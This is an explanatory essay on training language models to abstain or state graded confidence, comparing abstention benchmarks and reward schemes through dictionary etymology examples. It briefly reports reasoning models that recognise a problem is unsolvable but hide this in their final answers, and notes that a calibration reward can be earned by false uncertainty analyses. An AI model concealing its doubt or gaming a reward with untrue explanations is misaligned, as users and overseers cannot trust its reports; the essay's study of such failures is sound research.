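The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can recognize internally that a problem has no solution and still not state this in the answer. A suitable instruction helped in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, which suggests that some failures to abstain are habit. Arora and colleagues show that reinforcement learning need not reduce abstention if the reward allows for it. Their cautious model, trained only on mathematics, scored 0.677 on AbstentionBench,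 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and unnecessary abstentions. A standard Qwen3 chat model of the same size scored 0.590. With a bolder instruction, the trained model scored only 0.472.

AbstentionBench's original results are for older models such as GPT-4o and o1. Some newer models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, make few errors on obscure facts because they often abstain. OpenAI's guidelines and Anthropic's net score for Claude Opus 4.6 also favour abstention over error, but neither shows how the laboratories trained their models or whether any of the methods described here were responsible.

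### Graded labels instead of one refusal phrase

A dictionary editor can write "probably" or "perhaps", but most of these models can only answer or abstain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "I am sure" and "I am unsure" are too coarse and that a numerical confidence score would be more accurate.

An and Xu kept the two labels but trained the model to use them better. Their method samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. The model earns a reward for saying "sure" if at least five of the ten agree with its answer, and for saying "unsure" if fewer do. It earns a second reward if its answer is correct. Llama 3 8B trained this way answered 61.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without marking them unsure, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning. On Google users' questions, however, its accuracy still fell from 37.1% to 21.7%. Like other methods based on agreement,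 it would reward "sure" for a falsehood the model had learned, such as the "snob" story.

RLCR comes closer to a dictionary's graded labels, and a developer could adapt its reward by fixing a confidence for each label. The World Loanword Database's values for borrowings could be a starting point:

| Reply | Confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
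| No qualifier | 100% | 1 | −1 | Above 87.5% |
| "Probably" | 75% | 0.94 | −0.56 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| "Perhaps" | 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 25% to 62.5% |
| "I don't know" | None | 0 | 0 | Below 25% |

Training a model this way would reward it for using each label consistently, and a tester could check whether answers labeled "probably" were right about 75% of the time. An editor who thought a 25% chance was too low for "perhaps" could increase the penalty for that label.

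The results for RLCR suggest that this could work well on questions like those in training but much less well on others. With an average error of 21 points, a "probably" that should be right 75% of the time might be right only about half the time. This is a serious problem for etymology, because the words with known origins are mostly the well-documented ones.

### Giving the reason for doubt

In RLCR, the model writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, its calibration error rose from 3 to 9 points on HotpotQA and from 21 to 26 on other questions. Adding an analysis to the model with ordinary training reduced its error only from 37 to 34 points on HotpotQA. The analysis therefore helped, but the reward made a much bigger difference.

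GracefulRL gave no reward for explanations, but the model began to include them in its reasoning. In one case, it wrote that it might need "specific theorems that I'm not currently recalling", and then abstained. This is more informative than "I don't know" alone, because the user learns that the problem may have a solution the model can't find.

Neither method checks whether the explanation is true. RLCR's reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence, so an analysis full of false statements can earn the full reward if the answer is correct and the confidence is high. An explanation can also make an abstention less reliable. PhantomBench found cases where models correctly declined to explain invented terms but added false claims about related subjects.

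Dictionary editors give reasons that readers can check, such as the dates in the OED's note on "marmalade". A developer could train a model to do the same by grading the reason separately from the answer. If the model declined to give an origin for "posh", it could earn extra credit for adding that the first certain example is from 1914 and has nothing to do with ships, and lose credit for a made-up date. This would also address Liberman's complaint that "origin unknown" on its own hides what scholars have found. It would take more work than grading the answer alone, because someone would have to compile the evidence for every word.

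### Separating "nobody knows" from "I don't know"

AbstentionBench has a category for questions without a documented, commonly agreed answer, which would include "Where does 'dog' come from?" Models did better on this category than on the others, and almost perfectly on one set of questions. But the grader only decides whether a reply is an abstention. "I don't know" and "nobody has established the origin" get the same mark, so the results don't show whether the models distinguished between the two. The benchmark by Ren and colleagues uses separate labels for a faulty question and a gap in the model's ability, but it is a test, not a training method.

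R-Tuning could make the confusion worse. Suppose a model answers that "dog" comes from Old Norse, but the answer key is "origin unknown". The method would put the question in the uncertain set and train the model to reply "origin unknown" followed by "I am unsure", even though a lexicographer may be quite sure that the origin is unknown.

Reinforcement learning could treat the two replies differently:

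| Reply | Score for "friar" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| A specific origin | +1 if it is Latin *frater*, otherwise −1 | −1 |
| "Nobody has established the origin" | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

This scoring would discourage a model from guessing "origin unknown", whereas accuracy scoring can encourage it. If that answer is correct for 30% of obscure words, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a model that knows nothing about a word does better by saying "I don't know".

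Granite's results on MATH suggest that the model would first need some examples of both replies, since it can't learn to use one that it never tries. The examples would have to be a small enough share of the training data that the model didn't start giving those replies to every question. The developer would also need a reliable list of words whose origins etymologists don't know, and the disagreement over "ocean" shows that a single dictionary's label isn't enough. The developer could include only words that several recently revised dictionaries agree are of unknown origin, and record the date of each entry so that the list can change when scholars find an answer.
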